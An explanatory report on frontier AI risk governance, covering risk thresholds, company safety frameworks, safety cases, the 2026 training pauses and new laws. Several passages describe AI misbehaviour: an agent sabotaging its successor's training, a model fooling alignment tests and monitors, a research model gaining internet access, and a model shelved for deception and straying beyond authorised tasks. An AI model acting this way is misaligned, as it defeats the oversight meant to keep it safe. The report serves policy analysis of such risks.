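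Many AI companies prefer limits on added risk to limits on total risk, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that the result then depends on the starting point. If each new model may add 0.1 points compared with the models already on the market, ten successive models can all pass and together add a full point. The paper also finds that companies often leave out a safety margin for abilities that testers missed or safeguards that users get round. In the cyberattack example, a regulator who feared that the estimates were too low by a factor of three could set the working limit at 0.03 points, and the weaker model would then need safeguards too.

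### What the panel's figures imply for spending

The expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 1% if progress is rapid and 0.08% if it is slow. Its threshold, a tenth of 8.2 billion people, is 820 million deaths, so the expected deaths are at least

1% × 820 million = 8.2 million

0.08% × 820 million ≈ 0.66 million

Suppose a control would remove a tenth of this risk. A government that used HSE's £1 million for each death prevented could justify spending, under rapid progress, up to

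1% × 10% × 820 million × £1 million = £820 billion

| Progress | If the panel is right | If its estimate is ten times too high |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid | £820 billion | £82 billion |
| Slow | £66 billion | £6.6 billion |

The dispute over probabilities matters most for expensive controls. A control that costs £5 billion is worth buying in all four cases, so supporters and opponents don't need to agree on the probability. A £50 billion control is worth buying unless progress is slow and the panel's estimate is ten times too high. A £500 billion control is worth buying only if progress is rapid and the panel's estimate is about right.

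The effect of the control matters as much as the probability. If the control removes 1% of the risk instead of 10%, every figure in the table is ten times smaller. There is even less evidence about the effects of most controls than about the risk. The value of £1 million is also debatable. HSE took it from the appraisal of road schemes and considers higher values appropriate for risks that people particularly dread. The £1 million leaves out survivors' losses and, if everyone died, the loss of all future generations. The panel's figures are medians, and for small risks the mean is often higher than the median.

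The same forecasts can be compared with the British limit for individuals. Under rapid progress, a randomly chosen person has at least a 0.1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe over about four and a half years, or roughly one in 4,500 a year, which is about twice the limit for members of the public. Under slow progress, the chance is about one in 56,000 a year, which falls in the range where the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The risk under rapid progress would also fall in that range if the estimate were ten times too high.

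### When estimates differ a hundredfold

A tenfold error is modest in this field. For example, the two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 collaboration had final estimates of 20% and 0.12%. A government that can't tell which group is right needs a rule for acting under that uncertainty.

Suppose one adviser estimates a 10% risk of a catastrophe that would cost 1,000 units, and another estimates a 0.1% risk. The government can do nothing, require safeguards that cost 5 units and remove 80% of the risk, or ban the technology, which removes all the risk but costs 40 units in lost benefits. The table shows the average total cost of each option, including the remaining risk.

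| Option | If the risk is 10% | If the risk is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 1 |
| Safeguards | 25 | 5.2 |
| Ban | 40 | 40 |

Under the **expected value** rule, the government weights each adviser's estimate by how much it trusts that adviser, then picks the option with the lowest average cost. In this example, it should require safeguards if it gives the higher estimate more than about a 5% chance of being right. The rule is consistent and makes the trade-offs visible, but the answer can depend almost entirely on how bad the worst outcome is assumed to be. If a catastrophe cost a million units, a ban would have the lowest average cost even at a risk of 0.1%, and nobody knows what cost to assign to extinction. Paté-Cornell adds that an average is not enough for a decision-maker who is averse to extreme losses. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to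 such uncertain dangers.

A strict **precautionary principle** would require the ban because the higher estimate might be right. HSE applies a milder version, with stricter measures for risks that are more uncertain or whose harm is less reversible, and considers a ban only where the benefits can't justify the risk.

The main argument against precaution is that delay also causes deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* includes among the possible gains from rapid progress ten more years of life expectancy and over a million fewer deaths from diseases that nobody can yet eradicate. For illustration, if a control delayed such gains by a year and a million people died as a result, it would have to remove about 12% of the panel's 1% risk to save as many lives as were lost. If the risk were 0.08%, even removing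 it completely would prevent only 0.66 million expected deaths. This comparison counts only catastrophes by 2030 and assumes that they kill exactly a tenth of humanity. Extinction would also end the benefits of AI, which a delay would only postpone. Precaution can also create new dangers, as when a ban on one solvent leads factories to use a more hazardous one.

**Robustness.** The government can look for an option that does reasonably well whichever adviser is right. One way is to compare each option with the best one available under each adviser's estimate. Doing nothing could turn out as much as 75 units worse than the best option, a ban 39 units worse, and safeguards 4.2 units worse. Planners use related methods for climate and disaster risks.

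Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, applied this approach to governments' ability to respond to AI crises. They collected scenarios involving loss of control, concentrated power, biological threats and cyberattacks, and rated how much each government capability would help in them. They then ranked the capabilities under several decision rules, such as choosing what helps in most futures without backfiring, or protecting against only the worst futures. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. But when they included only measures that would stop a crisis outright, containing AI systems already in use ranked first, and mobilising institutions counted for almost nothing.

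The team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, so the rankings are only illustrative. The method also depends on the choice of scenarios. When US emergency planners drew up 15 national scenarios, 12 involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards it. Giving every scenario equal weight avoids an argument about probabilities, but it lets a far-fetched scenario count as much as a likely one.

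The government could pay for research before it chooses. If it gives the higher estimate a 5% chance of being right, its best option is to do nothing, at an average cost of 5.95 units. A perfect study would let it require safeguards only when they were needed, which would cut the average cost to 2.2 units, so the study is worth up to 3.75 units. If the government thinks the advisers are equally likely to be right, the study is worth only 2.1 units, because the government would usually require safeguards anyway.

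Real studies are much less informative, and the answer to one of the best questions from the 2023 collaboration would hardly have narrowed the gap between the two groups. The danger also continues during the research. HSE warns of "paralysis by analysis", in which people use the need for more information as an excuse for not deciding.

Safeguards do well in this example mainly because they are cheap and effective. If they cost 30 units, the government would prefer them to doing nothing only if it gave the higher estimate more than about a 37% chance of being correct, so the advisers' dispute would again affect the decision. Inexpensive, reversible controls are easier to justify under any of these rules, and a government can introduce them while it pays for better evidence.

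### Who is entitled to set the limit

An AI company that releases a risky model gets the revenue, while most of the people who might die in a catastrophe have no say in the decision. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies to decide how much risk is tolerable. In aviation, the FAA sets that limit rather than the manufacturers. Until regulators set one for AI, companies set it implicitly every time they release a model.

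Expected benefits to society may not be enough to justify exposing people who never agreed to the risk. HSE describes an equity-based approach in which everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection, so a risk above the limit is unacceptable "whatever the benefits". The limit for workers is ten times looser, which fits this idea to some extent because workers are paid and can in principle leave their jobs, but nobody can opt out of living in a world with advanced AI.

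HSE's procedure for hazardous substances shows one way to divide the work of setting limits. A working group that includes scientists, employers and employees first asks whether any level of exposure carries minimal risk. If none does, a second committee weighs the danger to health against the cost of reducing exposure. The public comments on the proposed limit before a commission approves it. For AI, Touzet and colleagues outline a system in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits set beforehand. They leave the choice of limits to democratic deliberation.

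The public may want a stricter limit than the statistics alone would justify. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the British government proposed licensing companies that run adventure activities, even though the historical risk of death was low. Public consultation supported the idea, and licensing began in 1996. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) treats such public concerns as a legitimate part of the decision. An economist might object that the money spent on licensing could have saved more lives elsewhere.

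A national regulator solves only part of the problem for AI. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would mostly kill people who can't vote there. A US regulator could ask people abroad what risk they would accept, but those people couldn't make the regulator act on their answers.

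## Company safety frameworks

The largest AI developers decide how much risk to accept under rules they write and publish themselves, called frontier safety frameworks. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have one.

### If-then commitments

A framework consists of if-then commitments. If a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company must have certain safeguards in place before going further. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* describes the same structure, in which companies set thresholds in advance, commit to specific measures at each one, and prepare to pause if the measures aren't ready. The table illustrates each part with an invented example.

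| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Feared harm | An AI agent secretly sabotages the training of its successor |
| Capability threshold | The agent can finish a month of AI research without help |
| Test | The agent tries to repeat 20 research projects that took people a month each |
| Safeguard | A separate system can block any change the agent makes to training code |
| Rule if the safeguard isn't ready | The company stops using the agent for research |

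The company also has to test often enough to notice when a model is approaching the threshold. Anthropic originally tested every three months. In October 2024 it extended this to six months, or to a fourfold increase in effective computing power, because the shorter interval had led to rushed tests. In the fastest of METR's trends, the longest task AI can finish doubles every 89 days, so it would roughly quadruple in six months. Anthropic also dropped a requirement for a sixfold safety margin between its models and the thresholds, explaining that the science of testing could not yet support a precise figure.

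With the same revision, Anthropic disclosed cases in which it had not fully met its own policy, which it lists on its website (Anthropic, 2026). One round of tests finished three days late, some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and the tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses posed more than minimal risk.

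### Automated AI research in three frameworks

The three best-known frameworks all cover AI that automates AI research. This matters for loss of control because an AI that does much of a company's research could tamper with the training of later models, and faster progress leaves people less time to notice.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is now at version 3.4, in force since July. A model reaches its threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed and the automation of research is plausibly a large part of the reason. Doubling means two years of progress in one. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, the two rates compare like this:

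normal year: 3 × 3 = 9 times

doubled rate: 9 × 9 = 81 times

The July revision settled a case that people inside Anthropic had debated. If progress would have fallen to half its old speed without AI, and AI only restores the old speed, the threshold isn't met, even though AI has doubled the speed of progress compared with what it would have been. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might well continue at the same pace instead of accelerating, and the threshold is meant to detect runaway self-improvement. That is a fair reading of the threshold's purpose, though a company in this position would already depend on AI for half its progress. A separate threshold covers AI systems that a company relies on so heavily that they could commit serious sabotage.

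Anthropic's planned safeguards for this threshold include ambitious security research, regular alignment tests, and public risk reports with outside review. The company plans to log all critical AI development and have AI systems search the logs for suspicious behaviour. The policy also makes recommendations for the whole industry. For example, developers should be able to show that no malicious insider, not even the chief executive, could use their models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic doesn't promise to follow these recommendations if other developers don't.

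OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for AI self-improvement. At "High", a model helps each researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineering assistant would. At "Critical", AI research is fully automated, which could be shown by a superhuman research agent or by several months of producing new model generations in a fifth of the time they took in 2024. The pace of progress could therefore double, meeting Anthropic's threshold, and still be well short of OpenAI's fivefold speed-up. This comparison is rough because the two companies measure speed differently.

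Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. Its 2025 versions set one threshold at AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and a higher one at AI that can, at a similar cost, do the work of any Google team that improves AI. Version 3.1 merges this risk area with misalignment, according to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment. Before a broad release, an internal body must approve a documented argument that the model is safe, according to a summary in ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*.

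| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | AI could replace all research staff, or progress doubles | "High": a capable assistant for every researcher. "Critical": full automation | In 2025: AI substantially speeds up progress, or can replace any team improving AI |
| Main safeguards | Stronger security, logs of all critical development, alignment tests, reviewed risk reports | "High": stronger security. "Critical": no further development until OpenAI has set adequate safeguards | Stronger security, and a safety case before broad release |
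| Who decides | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer | Company leaders, advised by a staff safety group and overseen by a board committee | An internal governance body |
| Looser than at first | No unconditional promise to pause | May release "High" models if safeguarded, and may relax rules if a rival does | – |
| Stricter than at first | Regular risk reports and some outside review | Covers misalignment during use inside the company | Higher security standard against misuse, and a governance section |

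Anthropic has changed its framework the most. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that, under the first version, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3.0, in February 2026, replaced this with plans that Anthropic expects to carry out whatever its rivals do, plus recommendations for the industry. Anthropic now promises to delay development only if it has clear evidence of a significant lead, or if all its leading competitors can make a strong case that they have contained the risk and it can't yet do the same. It says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases.

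OpenAI made the main change to its safety framework in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model with more than a "medium" risk. Under the 2025 version, it can release a high-risk model with suitable safeguards, and might release a critical-risk one if a rival has already released something similar.

### Where a probability enters

None of the three companies uses a stated probability of catastrophe to decide whether to go ahead. OpenAI wants to prevent harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, with existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples. A regulator could not use either description to calculate whether a company was within a limit such as a 0.1% chance of catastrophe a year.

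Anthropic says its risk reports quantify risk, but it rates the risks in words. In August 2026 it raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It also rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less confidence than before, because models had reached the top of the scale on its best tests.

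The frameworks also use forecasts of what AI will be able to do. On 10 November, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic told US regulators that it had met its threshold for automated research. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had seen from current ones. The day before, it had judged that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, and called that assessment uncertain. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

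This forecast has limited practical effect. The policy requires an outside review when a risk report covers a model past the threshold and leaves out important information. A prediction that future models will pass the threshold doesn't clearly trigger that rule, and it doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop.

### Safety cases

A capability threshold determines only when a company needs safeguards. To assess whether the safeguards are good enough, companies have begun to use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use them. A safety case starts with a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims that together should establish it, and supports each of those with evidence.

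Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains a real argument of this kind. Its main claim is that the risk from misaligned models is low. The table shows three of the supporting claims, simplified.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The models probably can't do much in secret | Capability tests | They are better at hiding things than the tests show |
| An unknown, severe fault in a model's goals that shows up everywhere is very unlikely | The record of earlier models, experience with training designed to cause trouble, a review of how these models were trained, alignment tests | The models recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks |
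| If there is such a fault, people are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe | Monitoring, code review, sealed test environments | Dangerous abilities appear suddenly in a larger model |

This layout helps a critic find the weak points. Put the chance of a hidden fault at 2% and the chance that the safeguards fail to contain it at 40%, both invented figures. The risk is then

0.02 × 0.40 = 0.8%

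But a model that fooled the alignment tests might also fool the monitors. If the safeguards fail 90% of the time against such a model, the risk rises to 1.8%, and better alignment tests would not necessarily reveal the problem. The report also includes a review in which Claude, Anthropic's own model, assesses the argument. This review might catch a mistake in the reasoning, but it is not evidence that Claude is honest.

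OpenAI wants structured safety documents before it continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts they can soon be as rigorous as aviation's, because new abilities emerge at each level of AI capability.

### The pauses of 2026

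On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused some training for two weeks. It was the first time the company had paused any development over safety concerns, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the security incident involving Hugging Face and to preliminary evidence that the company's unreleased model Astra might be "Critical" in cybersecurity. Fortune reported that OpenAI had already determined that Astra was "Critical", but OpenAI's statement was more tentative.

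By 1 September, OpenAI was sure that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step (*Path to Astra*). It was the first model OpenAI had put at that level, and the company released it the same month with stronger safeguards. This is roughly how an if-then commitment should work, because evidence of a dangerous ability led to a delay and then to new controls. It is also a fairly easy case, since the delay was short and OpenAI itself decided when the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI put the compute overhead of the new monitoring at 20%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

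A second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. This time OpenAI stopped both training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out what the company changed. Frontier training now takes place without live internet access, and OpenAI has its strongest models continually look for ways out of the sealed environment. Each model needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. A central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

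An agent that acts every ten seconds could take only three more actions in that time. But the time is counted from when somebody gives the order, so the half-hour delay in OpenAI's monitoring of coding agents could matter far more.

During the second pause, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, described more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The shelving is the clearest sign that OpenAI will give up a product for safety reasons, but it had little to do with capability thresholds. The Preparedness Framework tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, so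 a model can be below every threshold and still be too deceptive to release.

Anthropic, by contrast, argued in August that its safeguards already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported. However, it has not released its Mythos model to the general public. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields have to apply for Mythos. These restrictions are designed to control misuse and do little about a model that misbehaves on its own.

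On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A pause on releases protects the public from misuse of the new models, but it doesn't stop the company from using them for its own research, where Anthropic expects the danger of sabotage to arise first, according to its policy.

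Safeguards can also fail without anybody noticing. The August risk report disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers (programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers) meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons. The threshold and the required safeguard were both in writing throughout the gap. After the disclosure, Anthropic raised its rating of the past risk in that area.

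### Who checks the company's work

Companies have a conflict of interest when they write their own thresholds, run their own tests and judge their own results. The 2025 study *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* is one of several assessments that found the frameworks too loose. Frontier Risk thought version 3.1 improved Google DeepMind's framework overall, but found the new governance section thin and the company still reliant on its own judgement. A critic in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* approved of the clearer structure but argued that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI never specified how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

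The companies reply that precise rules soon become outdated. Anthropic found that fixed tests could miss new dangers or trigger warnings too early, and that detailed lists of future safeguards were too rigid. It concedes that its threshold for automated research "has proven difficult to operationalize", and it revised the definition in both April and July 2026. It had already reported in February that ruling out that a model had reached an earlier version of the threshold was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgements than it would like. The problem is real, but it is hard for outsiders to hold a company to a threshold that changes twice in four months, just as its models approach it.

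Outside review has been more useful than the formal rules. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its argument that the risk was very low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Five days later Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, though it based this on future models. METR saw extensive private data for the November review. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the redactions affected METR's findings.

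These reviews still depend heavily on the company. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that the company must consult about changes to the policy, can demand an outside review of any risk report. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, it had not done so for the August report. Anthropic also grades its own progress on its safety goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records one goal as complete almost three months early. The company had built an automated system to find ways round its biological weapons classifiers and compared the results with those of people it rewards for finding such flaws. The published method makes this more credible than an unexplained claim of completion, but Anthropic itself decided that the work counted as a success.

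The Financial Times reported in August that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. But OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) goes further and proposes placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with some. These evaluators should be less likely to miss something like the eleven-month gap than reviewers who read a finished report, but they can't stop a release unless the company or the law gives them that power.

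### The argument from competition

Anthropic defends dropping its unconditional promise by arguing that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace. It also argues that the careful developer could no longer do safety research on the best models.

Whether a careful company makes the world safer by pausing depends on how its rivals respond. In a hypothetical case, the careful company adds one percentage point to the yearly risk of catastrophe and its rivals together add three. Pausing removes the company's one point, so total risk increases only if the rivals' share rises above four points, for example because they lose a source of safety research or no longer have a careful competitor to match. Amodei believes a careful company strongly influences its rivals. He tells recruits to let the companies they turned down know which safety practice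 made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. His account suggests that such influence exists, but nobody has measured whether it outweighs the risk that Anthropic adds.

Every company that considers itself more careful than the rest can also make this argument, and if all of them rely on it, none will pause. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this problem. If the company justifies going ahead by pointing to the risks that others already create, it must publish its reasoning and get approval from both the board and the trust. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a clause about rivals that similarly commits the company to confirming that the risks have really changed, announcing any adjustment publicly, and checking that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Under both policies, the company that wants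 to go ahead also assesses the competition.

OpenAI's pauses are some evidence against the strongest form of the argument, because a leading company twice stopped important work voluntarily and went on to release new flagship models. But each pause lasted about two weeks, so they don't show what would happen if a company needed a year to make its safeguards work.

Both companies have signed a joint letter on "pacing the frontier", and Amodei wants governments and industry to govern the speed of AI development together. Britain's government has so far been gentler. In October, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warned that progress had outpaced several risk management practices, especially because dangers now emerge during a model's development. The institute offered to help companies write better standards but said it was not seeking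 to impose any.

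## Laws and international proposals

The European Union, California and New York have made compulsory some of what companies promise in their safety frameworks, but Britain has not. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, a consensus is emerging around laws that require developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
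|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Large-scale damage to health, safety, rights or society, with no number attached | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | The same as California's, after an amendment |
| Trigger | More than 10²⁵ operations in training, or designation by the European Commission | More than 10²⁶ operations; most duties also require yearly revenue above $500 million | Much the same as California's |
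| Main duties | Test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, secure it against theft | Publish and follow a framework, report on new models, report incidents within 15 days | Similar, with 72 hours to report incidents |
| Who checks | The Commission's AI Office, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The state's emergency office receives reports, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation | A new office in the financial regulator; penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
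| Start | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The operations are the arithmetic steps that computers perform to train a model, so California's trigger requires ten times as much computing as Europe's.

### The European code of practice

A code of practice from July 2025 sets out how developers of the most capable models can meet their duties under the AI Act. They can sign the code or show in another way that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.

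Signatories must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This is much broader than the definition by Bengio and colleagues, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible.

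For each risk, the company writes scenarios, models how the AI could lead to the harm, and estimates the probability and severity. The estimate can be a probability distribution, a score, or a position in a risk matrix. The company must also define measurable risk tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, and say which tiers it considers acceptable. It must leave a safety margin and may not go ahead with a model whose risk it finds unacceptable.

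The code also requires signatories to forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached so far, and to explain their assumptions and uncertainties. They may draw on surveys and pooled forecasts. The AI Office could compare the forecast dates with what happens, which would give it a record of how well each company predicts its own progress.

However, companies choose their own tiers. Two developers with equally dangerous models could set different thresholds and reach opposite decisions, and both would comply if the AI Office accepted their reasons.

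### What counts as a catastrophe in California and New York

SB 53 limits its definition of catastrophic risk to three kinds of event: a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a model carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; and a model evading the control of its developer or user. Large developers must also regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, which matters because sabotage of AI research would start inside the company.

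The law doesn't stop a company from releasing a model it considers dangerous. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described a shift in state bills from liability towards transparency, partly in response to the controversy over SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. New York's law moved in the same direction. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and banned releases that carried an unreasonable risk of such harm. The amended law adopts California's numbers and drops the ban.

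The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that both states count only harm from a "single incident". If an AI system helped criminals steal $1 million from each of 5,000 companies in unrelated frauds, the loss would be $5 billion, but arguably no single incident would reach the threshold. A catastrophe caused by people gradually handing over their decisions to AI would not count. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, left out the single-incident condition.

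The thresholds are also far below the expert panel's definition of catastrophe, the death of a tenth of humanity, which is about 16 million times larger than 50 deaths. The panel's forecast of a smaller event, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, is closer, but the states' financial threshold is a hundred times lower and their laws cover only certain kinds of event. No published forecast therefore gives the probability of the harm these laws define.

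### Voluntary testing and export controls

On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that asks companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. Just Security argued that the order could not lawfully have created one, because it invoked no existing statute and Congress had passed no new one.

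Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Anthropic's models. The Brennan Center (2026) described a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had to withdraw its two most advanced models and could not restore them until 1 July. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on 26 June OpenAI confirmed it would initially offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations vetted by the government, because of pressure from the administration. OpenAI said this should not become the long-term default.

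Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. No law requires companies to ask permission before releasing a model, but they now know that the government can take it off the market if they don't cooperate. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached a similar conclusion in June, citing the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6.

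The comparison with licensing is only partly fair, because a normal licence has published conditions that an applicant can try to meet and can challenge in court. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration finalised its testing framework in early August but declined to publish it. Conner notes that it is unclear which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether companies may also share their models with foreign governments. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit by the group Protect Democracy to obtain information about the framework. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell what harm the government is trying to prevent or how likely that harm must be before it acts.

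These events also show how hard it can be to tell whether a policy forecast has come true. The expert panel had given a 50% chance that a government would restrict a model's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 about two weeks after the survey closed. That fulfills the forecast only if a government request backed by pressure counts as a restriction.

### The September accord

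On 29 September, the White House announced another executive order, on "super intelligence", and an accord with the industry. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). A government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began work in October and told companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

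The accord contained four commitments without dates. In early December, its six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

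The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The order of the other deadlines is also awkward, because companies hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the standards. An auditor who checks a company against its own standards can find broken promises but can't easily conclude that the promises were too weak.

### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would give these arrangements a legal basis. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

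| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| When approval or testing applies | Under the new evaluation system, with no binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Testing before internal or external use |
| Strongest power | Blocking dangerous models | Refusing a licence | Blocking models, limiting the growth of capabilities, and holding developers liable for models' unintended actions against others |
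| Status on 4 December 2026 | Revised bill from Rep. Lori Trahan | Bill from Sen. Adam Schiff | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that directly addresses AI systems that automate AI research. Under the Act, a federal agency could require companies to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow or what goes into developing new models, and to maintain a set level of human oversight. The Act would also have models tested before a company uses them internally, so it could catch a dangerous research agent that the company never intended to sell. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which would be too late to catch such an agent.

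Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately. In METR's fastest trend, the length of task that AI can finish doubles every 89 days. Over 18 months, or about 548 days, it would grow by a factor of

2^(548/89) ≈ 71

With the slower doubling time of 131 days, the factor is about 18. Regulators would have to write the first standards for models far more capable than the ones Congress had in mind when it passed the law.

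None of the three is close to becoming law. As of mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act also lost its main Republican sponsor, Rep. Jay Obernolte, who is not formally on the revised bill. His office had announced the original version in July with backers from both parties (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*). That version would have taken precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, as the Foundation for American Innovation explained.

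### Proposals to slow down together

National laws can't bind developers in other countries, and each company and country fears falling behind if it slows down alone. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

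The statement argues that the world may need the option to slow AI development to gain time, and that it currently has no way to do so. It doesn't call for a slowdown now, and it names no speed limit, trigger or probability. People who disagree about the size of the risk can therefore support it, since even those who consider a catastrophe unlikely may want the option.

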